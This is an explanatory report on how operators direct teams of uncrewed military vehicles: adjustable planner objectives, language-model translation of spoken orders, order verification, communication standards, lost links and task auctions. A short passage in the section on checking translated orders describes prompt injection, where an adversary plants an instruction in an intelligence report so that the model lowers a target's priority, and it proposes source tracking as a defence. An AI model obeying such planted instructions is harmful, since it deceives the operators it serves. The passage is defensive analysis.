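After a tutorial, a short test and 15 minutes of practice, each person directed the four vehicles in two 20-minute missions, each with ten moving targets to find. Two of the four targets that first appeared as "unknown" were hostile, and the operator had to reclassify them when intelligence arrived by chat. The person with the best results would receive a $100 gift card.

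In one mission the rules of engagement never changed: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new rules arrived every five minutes:

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Search as much area as possible for new targets; tracking matters little; no attacks |
| 5–10 | Search the two southern quadrants; second, track known targets; no attacks |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, destroy hostile targets |
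| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets |

Neither adjustable version could express all of these orders. Between minutes 10 and 15, an operator with free combination could select tracking, fuel and destruction, but could not rank them. An operator with a single choice had to keep switching, because the planner scheduled no attacks when tracking was selected and gave tracking almost no weight when destruction was selected.

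The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking time or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this result doesn't show that the three versions are equally good.

The single-choice group found significantly more targets than either other group in the first five minutes of the changing mission. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the thesis that first reported the experiment, Clare (2010) argued that matching the planner's objective to the operator's would save mental steps in judging a plan. The order at this stage had one main aim, which suited the single-choice version well. But people who could combine objectives freely could have produced the same weights by selecting area coverage alone, so the single choice probably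 helped by preventing operators from adding other aims.

The single-choice method also had a serious drawback. Three people, all in the single-choice group, destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the rules forbade it. Each had presumably taken two steps to do so, first selecting destruction and then approving the launch. Nobody in the fixed-weights group broke this rule, even though the planner proposed attacks they had not asked for.

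Clare and colleagues suspect that the extra switching made mistakes more likely. With both missions pooled, the single-choice group changed the objective function 28.3 times on average, compared with 12.4 times for the free-combination group. The single-choice group made at least one change in 67 per cent of its visits to the comparison screen, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. But the researchers also say that inexperience, too little training or poor design could explain the violations. There were also only three cases, and if three offenders were spread at random over three groups of ten, they would all land in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

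The free-combination group scored highest on situation awareness, answering questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, although one of these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The free-combination and single-choice groups also reclassified unknown targets more accurately than the group with fixed weights.

The groups with adjustable weights also reacted faster, but only at certain moments in the changing mission. Just before minute 4, both groups answered a chat question faster than the fixed-weights group. At about minute 18, only the free-combination group was significantly faster. Reaction times did not differ in the mission with constant rules. The groups also did not differ in how busy they were, by the software's measurements or by their own ratings.

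Clare and colleagues think that operators who manage the objectives themselves stay more involved in the mission, and that faster replies are a sign of spare mental capacity. But part of the difference may be because people with fixed weights had to deal with unwanted attack proposals, which could have slowed their replies without affecting how well they understood the situation.

All three groups together found 11 per cent more targets when the rules changed than when they stayed the same. The experiment cannot show whether changing the rules caused this difference, because the changing mission began with an order to search for new targets and each new message also reminded people of their goals.

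The free-combination group rated their own performance and confidence highest, but were no more satisfied with the planner's plans than the other groups were. In the single-choice group, four of the ten complained in writing that they could select only one quantity. Several participants, including some with adjustable weights, saw vehicles that seemed idle and couldn't understand why the planner gave them nothing to do. One person with free combination wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The preview screen did not prevent such complaints, and because all three groups had it, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

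The simulated mission was easier than a real one in some respects. The sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm. The researchers had chosen the five quantities to match the results they would measure, and the orders were for much the same things. An order like "photograph the convoy before it leaves at 14:30" would not have matched any of the five. Only one participant had served in the military, though an earlier experiment with OPS-USERS had found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience.

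### An earlier study of mission planning

Forest and colleagues had already let people adjust weights before a mission, though not during it. Clare and colleagues report that six participants in that study planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft against targets with known values and risks. In some versions, participants could change the weights of five factors: the total value of the targets, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions asked for a high target value and a short mission.

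By these two criteria, the best plans came from a version in which participants could not change the weights. Participants nevertheless gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control, found it more intuitive and trusted its plans more. The researchers learned from talking to them afterwards that they had set their own limits on risk and considered factors other than value and time.

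If a participant accepts a lower target value to avoid a dangerous route, the plan scores worse on the two official criteria but may still be the better plan. Whether it is better depends on how much risk the commander will accept, and the instructions emphasized only value and time. The study therefore doesn't establish that people should leave the weights alone, but it does show that operators with adjustable weights may pursue aims that the commander never stated. In a real mission, a commander who has a view on risk would need to tell the operator.

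Six participants are too few for firm conclusions. They had up to 15 minutes to make a plan, and each search took 20 to 30 seconds. Clare and colleagues tested faster decisions with 30 participants. In both studies, participants preferred having more control, but it did not significantly improve their overall results.

### Orders in plain language

With speech, operators would not need menus or checkboxes. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* points out that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and that soldiers would rather keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. An ordinary sentence can also combine a goal, a deadline and a condition, which no single menu offers.

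Strachan's *Team Players* lists several such systems that existed before 2026, including an Army research system that used statistical methods to infer what a soldier wanted from a robot. Word2Wave, from the University of Florida, and OceanChat, from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame, use language models to turn instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. Primordial Labs sells Anura, which lets people assign tasks to uncrewed vehicles by voice. Strachan gives no error rates for any of these systems.

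The main difficulty is that a planner needs much more precision than a listener does. "S3 now matters most" could mean at least four things:

| Possible meaning | What the planner would need |
|---|---|
| S3 is worth more than before | A higher weight on S3 |
| S3 comes before any number of other sites | S3 alone in the highest priority class |
| Go to S3 next | A constraint on the order of visits |
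| Reach S3 even if it is dangerous | A higher weight on S3 and a looser limit on risk |

An operator using a menu has to pick one of these readings, but in a plain-language system the language model may pick one without the operator noticing. Strachan warns that such models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change the meaning of an order. The guess will be right in many cases, because people often leave out what seems obvious. The danger is greatest when two readings produce the same plan at first but different plans later, for example when fuel runs low and the planner has to drop a site.

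### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The largest public effort of this kind is the US military's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition offering up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026. According to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the organizers wanted software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a whole fleet of vehicles of different makes. Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to complete each round of work to go on to the next.

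Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He added that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

Sample orders from the competition would leave an orchestrator a lot to work out for itself. One that Strachan quotes is "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". If the vessel's radar reaches 25 kilometres, the two halves of the order conflict, and the order doesn't specify which is the hard constraint. A person might fall back to 26 kilometres, or stay at 20 and accept the risk. Another example, which Breaking Defense quotes, tells the vehicles to stay put, save their batteries and wait for new tasks unless a threat crosses a certain line, but doesn't specify what they should do if one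 does.

The guidance to companies also required the orchestrator to work when the radio link is intermittent. It had to show operators realistically whether they could reach the vehicles and what the vehicles would do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This matters especially with speech, because a fluent reply can make operators think the vehicles have received an order when only the ground station has.

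Most of what is known about the competitors comes from the press. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies. Applied Intuition led one of the teams, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. DroneDJ, citing Bloomberg, reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also took part. The competition had five phases, beginning with software.

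Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's models would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. They would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Several defence officials likewise thought that generative AI in general should translate commands and not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

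This limit is less clear in practice. If a model translates "S3 now matters most" into a priority class instead of a weight, it also commits the aircraft to giving up any number of other sites for S3. If it misidentifies the site in a strike order, it changes the target, although it has no authority over targets.

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the US Defense Department is now called, announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which carried the announcement, described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet and quoted Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, as saying that the new capabilities reduce the operator's workload. Strasiser is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare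 Command* (2026) reports that the project is setting up a new military command for autonomous systems.

The announcement named no companies and did not mention language models. It also gave no test results, which the department will publish when the competition ends. Until then, there is no official figure for how many vehicles one person directed in the trials or how often the software misunderstood an order.

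### Checking a translated order

A system can reduce the danger of a wrong translation by checking the translation before the vehicles act. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, used in a system of the same name from the company MSBAI. The system is for engineering and for operating equipment such as spacecraft, and it has also coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A language model turns the user's intent into records with fixed fields and units. A separate rules engine then compares each important action with hard limits and can block it. A method that engineers have validated for the purpose, such as a physics simulation or a collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the final decision.

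The advantage of this design is that the check does not depend on the language model. A second language model might share the first one's blind spots, while a rule that forbids flight below 100 metres works the same way however the order was phrased. But rules can only catch some kinds of error:

| Error in the translated order | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| It names a site that doesn't exist | Comparison with the list of sites |
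| It gives a height without a unit | Required fields in the record |
| It sends an aircraft into a forbidden valley | Hard limits in a rules engine |
| It needs more fuel than the aircraft have | The planner's test of feasibility |
| It names S2 when the operator meant S3 | The operator |

A mistaken order to go to S2 would pass every automatic check, because the order is valid, legal and feasible. So would an order in which the model has turned a preference into a strict rank. The operator can catch such errors only if the system shows its interpretation. Repeating the words "S3 now matters most" would not help, because they fit all four meanings. A useful reply would be more like "A goes to S3 now and arrives in 12 minutes; nobody photographs S2", which is a one-sentence "what if" preview.

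Prompt injection, which Strachan mentions, is a further problem. An adversary puts instructions where a language model will read them, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. If an orchestrator reads intelligence reports as well as orders, an adversary might plant an instruction in a report to lower S3's priority. Rules would not stop this, because operators are allowed to lower priorities. The software would have to record where each instruction came from and accept changes of priority only from the operator's own channel.

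GURU's published results leave open how well language models translate orders to vehicles, because the main figures are for other tasks. In one of these, operating a program that displays scientific data, additional knowledge and training raised the success rate from 55 to 75 per cent.

Even a much lower error rate would matter over a whole mission. Suppose a model misinterprets one order in 50 and the operator gives 40 orders. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 55 per cent. If the operator reads each interpretation and catches nine errors out of ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 8 per cent. But this takes 40 careful readings, and an operator with several vehicles to watch may start approving interpretations without reading them.

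## Sending the change to the vehicles, and what holds when it does not arrive

When the operator approves a new plan, only the control station has it. Aircraft A and B follow the old plan until a message with the new one arrives and passes their checks. The content of that message also limits what the vehicles can do if they later lose contact. A vehicle that has received only a list of waypoints cannot work out which one to give up when fuel runs low.

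### The parts of an order

The table below lists the parts of a complete order to put S3 first and compares them with two widely used standards. STANAG 4586, from NATO, connects control stations to uncrewed aircraft of different makes; the details here are from its third edition. MAVLink is an open message format common on small drones. The US armed services have built their own control-link standard, the Joint Program Office's *RAS-A MAVLink Control Link IOP*, on it.

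| Part of the order | Example | STANAG 4586 | MAVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Control station 1 | ID number | ID number |
| Identity check | Secret key of station 1 | Authorized connection | Passkey to take control; optional signatures |
| Change | S3 moves to the top priority class | Routes, payload commands, constraints | Numbered list of waypoints and actions |
| Version | 8, replacing 7 | Sequence field exists but is unused | Plan ID |
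| Time issued | 14:00 | In payload commands | Not in plan items |
| Expiry | 14:10 | Not in payload commands | Not in plan items |
| Acknowledgement | "A has version 8" | If the sender requests it | At the end of every upload |
| Report of execution | "A has photographed S3" | Activity status and completion | Each item reached |

An acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived or that the vehicle accepted it. The operator needs an execution report to know that the vehicle carried out the order.

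MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* describes how a new plan reaches a vehicle. The station first sends the number of items in the plan. The vehicle then requests the items one at a time and, once it has them all, sends an acknowledgement with an ID for the new plan. If an item doesn't arrive within 250 milliseconds, the vehicle repeats its request, up to five times. The vehicle must keep the old plan until it has accepted the whole new one, so an interrupted upload doesn't leave it with an incomplete plan.

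The vehicle then broadcasts the plan's ID regularly, and the station can compare it with the ID it has stored. But the ID may be a random number or a checksum of the file, in which case the station can tell that two plans differ but not which is newer.

### Standards for routes and standards for priorities

A MAVLink plan has no field for an item's priority, and the vehicle works through the list in order. To put S3 first, the operator can upload a reordered list or send a short command that makes S3 the current item. The command is faster, but A then continues from S3 to the end of the list and skips S1.

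STANAG 4586 can express somewhat more. Its mission messages describe routes and waypoints, but its payload commands have an "Activity ID", a number that links a command to a goal, behaviour or constraint. The number identifies the goal but does not rank it. A separate group of autonomy messages lets the station send constraints on an activity and the vehicle respond to them. Manufacturers can also define private messages for their own vehicles. These messages could include a priority, but other manufacturers' vehicles would not necessarily support them.

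*OpenUxAS*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's open-source software for teams of uncrewed vehicles, consists of separate services that exchange messages. These messages describe tasks as well as routes. A task message can list the eligible vehicles and has a field for a priority number, whose effect depends on the planner.

C2SIM, a standard from the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, is closer to a commander's written order. Command systems use it to exchange orders and reports with simulators and robotic systems. An order can name the unit that should act, the task, the start time and the desired effect. An autopilot can't fly such an order directly, so a planner has to turn it into routes.

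These standards can therefore work together, with a task or goal going to the planner and a route going from the planner to the autopilot. If the planner is on the ground, the vehicle receives only the route, so after losing contact it can't revise the route to fit the priorities behind it. An onboard planner can still make such revisions if the message included the priorities.

### An order in 100 bits

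Bandwidth also limits what an order can contain, especially under water. Radio waves fade quickly there, and acoustic links usually carry less than 10,000 bits per second, with long delays. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater vehicle designed to receive new orders at very low frequencies through a compact magnetoelectric antenna.

Their orders take up only 100 bits. Four bits select a pattern, such as a circle or a back-and-forth search, and up to six 8-bit numbers set details such as speed, depth and radius. Other bits let the receiver correct up to two errors and recognize where the message begins and ends. By comparison, the fields of a single MAVLink waypoint take up 304 bits, and a search pattern needs many waypoints.

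The orders are this short partly because they omit most of the safeguards in the table. Abdullah and colleagues describe no field for the sender, the time of issue or an expiry time. Their format has four bits of padding, which could hold a version number from 0 to 15.

Switching the vehicle to a new behaviour took less than 50 milliseconds per waypoint on average, although the abstract gives this as the time for the whole switch. A square with four waypoints took 26 milliseconds in total, while a circle with 36 took up to 1.62 seconds. Even that is fast enough for most changes of mission, but the measurements come from a simulation on a desktop-class processor, not from the vehicle's own computer.

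In a laboratory tank, the real vehicle responded to four changes of target depth within 75 seconds and took about five seconds to settle after each one. The commands reached it through its ordinary software connection instead of the antenna. In freshwater springs, it ran a script stored on board. None of these tests sent an order through the water, so they don't show how often one would arrive.

### Commands from a parked F-35

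In spring 2026, a pilot in an F-35 fighter on the ground directed an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone from General Atomics. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), the pilot used a tablet to order manoeuvres, adjust waypoints and have the drone pass on tracking data about other aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that the commands went through a satellite in low Earth orbit and that the drone sent back its position, altitude and velocity. Autonodyne, which supplied the tablet software, says the flight lasted three and a half hours.

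Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* calls such commands "intent-based", but one of its examples is moving to a waypoint, which in Miller's scheme is a plan rather than a goal or a priority. None of the published commands changed how the drone should choose between tasks.

General Atomics says the test validated the hardware, software and networks needed for this kind of teamwork. The companies' statements don't include the number of commands, the delay or the share that failed to arrive, so the test shows that the connection can work but not how reliable it is. The pilot also didn't have to fly the F-35 while sending commands.

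When a mission uses several drones, an update can reach one and miss another. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes an exercise with several drones, in which an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58As. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the Air Force's new combat drones in formation on 26 October 2026.

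### Late and lost orders

STANAG 4586 allows a delay of up to two seconds for a waypoint message and 200 milliseconds for a command that steers a camera. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 100 metres in two seconds, which rarely matters for a route to a distant site. An order that waits several minutes for a connection is more dangerous, because the situation may have changed by the time it arrives.

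Repeating messages makes a failed upload less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose a radio link loses 30 per cent of messages at random. To receive each plan item, a MAVLink vehicle needs both its request and the station's reply to get through, which happens 49 per cent of the time. With one attempt and five repeats, the chance of failing to receive a particular item is 0.51⁶, or about 1.8 per cent. For a ten-item plan, the chance that at least one item fails and the vehicle keeps its old plan is about 16 per cent.

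The last acknowledgement can also be lost, in which case the vehicle has switched to the new plan but the station doesn't know it. Acknowledging the acknowledgement doesn't remove the doubt, because that message might not arrive either. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that can only agree on a time to attack by sending messengers through enemy territory. In practice, the vehicle regularly broadcasts its plan ID, which resolves the doubt once the link works again.

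### Relays

A relay aircraft can reduce the number of lost messages when a hill or a long distance prevents a direct link. Shield AI and the European company Destinus tested this in Oklahoma, in a flight reported in June 2026. According to MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), a V-BAT reconnaissance drone relayed messages between a ground station and several Destinus Hornets. The Hornets had received their plans before launch, and the Hivemind software had to adapt their paths when the plans were updated in flight.

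Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* adds that a Hornet received a new target location through the V-BAT and planned a low route to it without anyone editing waypoints. The operator still decided whether to attack. Shield AI (2026) says that in an earlier campaign in Spain, the software also rerouted a Hornet when restricted areas changed during the flight. The new target location changed the goal, while the new restricted areas changed a hard constraint.

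These are company claims, with no published data on how many updates arrived, how long they took or what happened if the relay itself lost contact.

A relay also makes acknowledgements harder to interpret. If the station receives one from the V-BAT, the order may still not have reached the Hornets, so the Hornets have to send their own. Each added link can also fail. If both links deliver 90 per cent of messages, 81 per cent reach the Hornets. The relay is then worth using if the direct link delivers 50 per cent, but not if it delivers 95.

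### Contradictory and forged orders

Two operators can give one vehicle contradictory orders, for example during a handover between control stations. In the MAVLink message set, a station can request control of a vehicle and receive the refusal "Already under control". STANAG 4586 requires an authorized connection for mission commands and a separate authorization for each type of payload, so one operator may control the flight while another controls the camera.

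Even when exclusive control keeps two stations from steering the same aircraft, their orders can conflict. One operator may send A to S3 while the camera operator waits for a view of S1. Obeying the newest order isn't always right, because the older one may have come from a higher headquarters. The commander has to decide in advance whose priorities come first, and the software needs each sender's rank as well as the time of each order.

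Neither an ID number nor the optional checksum in STANAG 4586 protects against forged orders, because neither proves who sent a message. The checksum is a simple sum of the message's bytes, so a forger can calculate it as easily as the real station can. It detects many accidental errors, but not deliberate changes.

A cryptographic signature offers much better protection, since only someone with the secret key can produce it. An adversary could still record a genuine order and send it again later. The vehicle can reject the copy if the signature also covers a version number or an expiry time. But if the adversary captures a control station with its keys, forged orders will pass all these checks until someone cancels the keys.

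### An update that reaches A but not B

In the invented mission, both aircraft start with version 7 of the plan. A photographs S1 and then S3, while B photographs S2. The commander now wants S3 first. B is only four minutes from S3, so the planner on the ground produces version 8, in which B goes to S3 and A takes S1 and S2. The update reaches A, but B is behind a ridge:

| Time | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
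|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The station sends version 8 | The station sends version 8 |
| 14:01 | Accepts it, drops S3 and continues to S1 | Receives nothing and continues to S2 |
| 14:05 | On the way to S1 | Would have reached S3 under version 8 |
| 14:09 | On the way to S1 | Photographs S2 and starts to circle |
| 14:11 | Photographs S1 and turns towards S2 | Circles over S2 |
| 14:21 | Photographs S2 again | Circles over S2 |

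No vehicle photographs S3, although it is now the most important site. Under the old plan, A would have reached it at 14:23. The partial update is worse than no update because the new plan has A leave S3 to B.

Version numbers let the operator notice the problem early. If the display shows "A: 8, B: 7", the operator can send version 9 to A at 14:03, telling it to go to S3 and then S1. A reaches S3 at about 14:12. B continues to S2 under the old plan, so the aircraft still visit all three sites.

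Alternatively, both aircraft can store version 8 but not start it until the station confirms that both have it. If B doesn't acknowledge version 8, the station never sends the confirmation, and A photographs S3 under version 7 at 14:23. This method is slower, but it works even if the operator is busy. The confirmation could still reach only one aircraft.

Version numbers alone don't stop a vehicle from acting on an old message. Suppose a relay stores version 8 and doesn't deliver it to B until 14:15. B still has version 7, so it accepts version 8 and leaves for S3, which A has already photographed. If the message had an expiry time of 14:10, B would discard it.

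But if B comes back into contact at 14:08, it will accept version 8, which is newer than its current plan and hasn't expired, and turn away from S2 one minute before reaching it. To prevent this, the station should also address version 9 to B, with S2 as its task, and the relay should delete version 8 when version 9 arrives. Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. If B's clock is ten minutes slow, B will accept version 8 until 14:20.

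Even with these measures, the operator cannot know at 14:03 whether B failed to receive version 8 or received it but its acknowledgement was lost. In the second case, B is already on its way to S3, and version 9 sends A there as well. S2 then has to wait until the operator can contact one of them. That is a reasonable risk here, because two visits to S3 are better than none. If both aircraft were armed, sending them to the same target could be a much more serious mistake.

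If A and B can communicate directly, A could pass version 8 on to B, or the two could divide the sites again themselves.

### What vehicles do after losing contact

When a vehicle receives no messages, the link may have failed or the operator may have no new orders. To distinguish the two, control stations and vehicles exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, and the vehicle treats the link as lost if these stop for a set time. If that time is too short, the mission is interrupted whenever a hill briefly blocks the signal, but if it is too long, the vehicle may spend minutes on a plan that the operator is trying to cancel.

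There are four common ways to continue. In the example, B could respond to the lost link at 14:03 as follows:

| Setting | What B does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Photographs S2 at 14:09 | The plan may be out of date |
| Hold | Circles behind the ridge | The ridge continues to block the link |
| Return | Flies home | S2 loses its aircraft |
| Continue until authority expires | Photographs S2 at 14:09 and flies home at 14:15 | Someone has to choose a suitable time in advance |

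The right setting depends on the task. A helicopter-like drone inspecting a bridge can often hover safely, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving and burning fuel. Holding makes more sense if the aircraft first climbs to a height where the link is likely to work. A long search far from base could become impossible if the aircraft returned after every short interruption. In DARPA's CODE flights, aircraft continued their mission without communications.

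Different permissions can also expire at different times. A vehicle might be allowed to take photographs for an hour without contact, but lose permission to attack as soon as the link fails. Shield AI (2026) says that in a later test in Spain, the Hornet carried out its final attack manoeuvre on the operator's command. If such a command is always necessary, a vehicle that loses contact before receiving it can't attack.

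The manufacturer determines which of these settings the vehicle offers, and the commander can issue a standing order on which to use. The operator or ground crew usually enters the choice before launch. STANAG 4586 lists the lost-link strategy among the pre-flight functions and treats it as specific to each vehicle, so two aircraft under the same control station may behave differently. In JAUS, another family of standards for uncrewed vehicles, a vehicle can send a message reporting how it detects a lost link and what it will do, as shown in OpenJAUS's *ReportCommsLostConfiguration*. The operator can use this report to check the settings before launch, but can change them later only over a working link.

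The operator also needs this information to plan for the other vehicles. Sending A to S3 was a good solution because B would continue to S2. If B's setting were "return", no vehicle would be heading to S2, and the operator would have to add S2 to A's list.

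## How the vehicles divide the work again after a change

Once A and B have received the new weight for S3, they have to agree on which of them goes where. The vehicles in OPS-USERS did this with the consensus-based bundle algorithm of Choi and colleagues, which works like an auction without an auctioneer.

### How the auction works

Each vehicle keeps a list of the tasks it intends to carry out, called a bundle. The vehicles fill and correct their bundles in repeated rounds:

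1. Each vehicle calculates how much each task would add to the score of its own plan. This gain is its bid. It adds the task with the highest bid to its bundle, unless it knows of a higher bid from another vehicle, and continues until the bundle is full or it can't win anything else.
2. It tells its neighbours, the vehicles in direct radio contact, the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. It also passes on how recent its information about each vehicle is.
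3. A vehicle that learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task, along with every task that it added to the bundle later.
4. The vehicles repeat these steps until nobody has to drop anything.

The vehicle must also drop the later tasks because its bids on them depended on the earlier ones. On its own, S3 might be worth 4 to B. If B plans to visit S2 first, it reaches S3 later, so S3 adds only 3, which is what B bids. If A then outbids B for S2, B could fly straight to S3, so its bid of 3 is out of date.

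The vehicles need only each other's bids to divide the work again, not positions or routes. In OPS-USERS, four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second.

### What the auction guarantees

The vehicles are guaranteed to reach a division in which no two have the same task only when three conditions are met. Every vehicle must be able to communicate with every other, directly or through other vehicles. The tasks must stay the same while the vehicles bid, and the gain from a task must never increase as a vehicle adds other tasks to its bundle.

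Scores that include fuel can break this last condition. Two neighbouring sites may each be too far away to be worth the flight, but once a vehicle is going to one of them, visiting the other takes almost no extra fuel. The second site's gain then rises, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

*Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, summarizes the original proof's results on speed and quality. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of tasks times the network's diameter (the number of hops between the two vehicles furthest apart in the network). The outcome is the same as if a central planner had repeatedly picked the most valuable remaining pair of vehicle and task. For scores with diminishing gains, this greedy method always achieves at least half the best possible total.

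The total score can come close to that lower limit. Suppose one aircraft scores a northern site at 10 and a southern site at 9, while another scores them at 9 and 0. The first aircraft wins the northern site and the second gets the southern site, for a total of 10. If they swapped, the total would be 18.

In a real mission, tasks also change while the vehicles are still calculating. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated teams of four robots that received new tasks as they worked. One method they tested was a version of the bundle algorithm in which each robot bids at its own pace. In 59 of its 750 runs, the team stalled before visiting every site. When the simulated calculations took no time, all 750 runs finished.

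### Tripling the weight of S3

Suppose A and B each have enough fuel for only one more site. They score the three sites as follows:

| Aircraft | S1 | S2 | S3 before the change | S3 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 12 |

At first, A takes S1 for 8 points and B takes S2 for 7. Nobody visits S3, and the total is 15.

The operator now triples the weight of S3, and the aircraft hold a new auction. S3 has become the best site for both of them, so A bids 9 and B bids 12. After they exchange bids, A drops S3 because its bid is lower, and returns to S1. B keeps S3, so neither aircraft visits S2, although the operator did not change that site's weight.

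The planner's formula gives this division a new total of 20, and no other division scores more than 17. But the operator may have meant that S3 should replace S1, or may not have realized that any site had to be dropped.

The size of the increase matters less than the operator might expect. B changes course once the weight rises by more than 75 per cent, because S3 is then worth more than 7 to it. An increase of 50 per cent therefore changes nothing, and doubling the weight sends the aircraft to the same sites as tripling it. If only A received the new weight, A would take S3 and the team would drop S1 instead.

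### Showing the operator what a change costs

A display that shows only the total score would show this change as an improvement of a third. OPS-USERS also showed the operator which tasks the vehicles could not fit in, which is more useful but still easy to misread. The list would contain one site both before and after the change, so an operator who only glanced at its length wouldn't notice that S2 had replaced S3.

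The display therefore needs to compare the two plans task by task:

| Site | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A |
| S2 | B | **Nobody** |
| S3 | Nobody | B |

With longer bundles, a site can stay in the plan even though the vehicle may now arrive after the convoy has left. The comparison should include arrival times and mark any that have moved past a deadline. In a mission with 50 tasks, the full table would be too long to read in a hurry, so the dropped and late tasks should come first.

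It would also help to show what the team would lose by keeping S2. If the operator makes both S2 and S3 compulsory, the best plan sends A to S2 and B to S3 for a total of 17, and the team gives up S1. The operator can then ask the commander whether S1 or S2 matters more, instead of leaving the choice to a difference of three points.

### Bidding on a vehicle's behalf

An operator may also object to the choice of vehicle, for instance because B's camera seems to have fogged over. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator enter a bid in the auction on a vehicle's behalf. Each bid carries a priority level, and the operator's bid replaces the vehicle's own. In the example, the operator could raise A's bid for S3 from 9 to 13. A would then outbid B, which bid 12, and go to S3,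 while B would return to S2.

Guillet and colleagues tested the method in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. A robot that reached a site might discover a follow-up job there that only some robots could do. A program standing in for the operator knew some of these jobs in advance and bid on behalf of robots with the right skills.

When the program intervened on every task, the total delay between discovering tasks and completing them fell by 24 to 30 per cent in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, 39 of the 40 follow-up jobs required the same skill, and the ordinary auction produced 17 per cent less delay. The program had directed most of the work to a single robot.

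A human operator would sometimes predict the wrong job, so these figures show the value of good information more than the results people would achieve. The interventions also required more messages. If the operator loses contact, the last bid stays in force because the robots' own bids have too low a priority to replace it. A would remain committed to S3 even if a strong headwind made B the better choice. An expiry time on the operator's bids would limit this problem.

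### Replanning everything or only a part

When a new task appears, the vehicles could release all their tasks and start the auction again. This gives them the most freedom, but it discards a division they had already agreed on. Keeping their tasks and bidding only on the new one is faster, but vehicles with full bundles can't take part. In the three-site example, both aircraft are full, so neither would bid on S3 and the operator's order would have no effect.

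Buckman and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the vehicles release only the tasks with the lowest bids. The vehicles added these tasks to their bundles last, so the remaining bids don't depend on them.

| Method | What the vehicles release | Number of rounds grows with |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | Nothing | Diameter |
| Partial replanning | Tasks with the lowest bids | Released tasks × diameter |
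| Full replanning | All tasks | All tasks × diameter |

The middle row holds if the team had finished dividing the old tasks before the new one appeared, and if it picks the lowest bids from the whole team.

The team can then work out how many tasks to release by dividing the time available by the network's diameter and by the duration of one round. With a diameter of 3 and rounds of 0.1 seconds, a team that must answer the operator within six seconds can release 20 tasks. The team can also leave some vehicles out of the new auction, which may shorten the path messages must travel.

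In the three-site example, releasing one task is enough. The lowest bid is B's 7 for S2, so B releases S2 and takes S3, as in a full auction. But if the scores for S3 were swapped, with 12 for A and 9 for B, a full auction would send A to S3 and B to S2, for a total of 19. With one release, only B would still be free to take S3, and the total would be 17.

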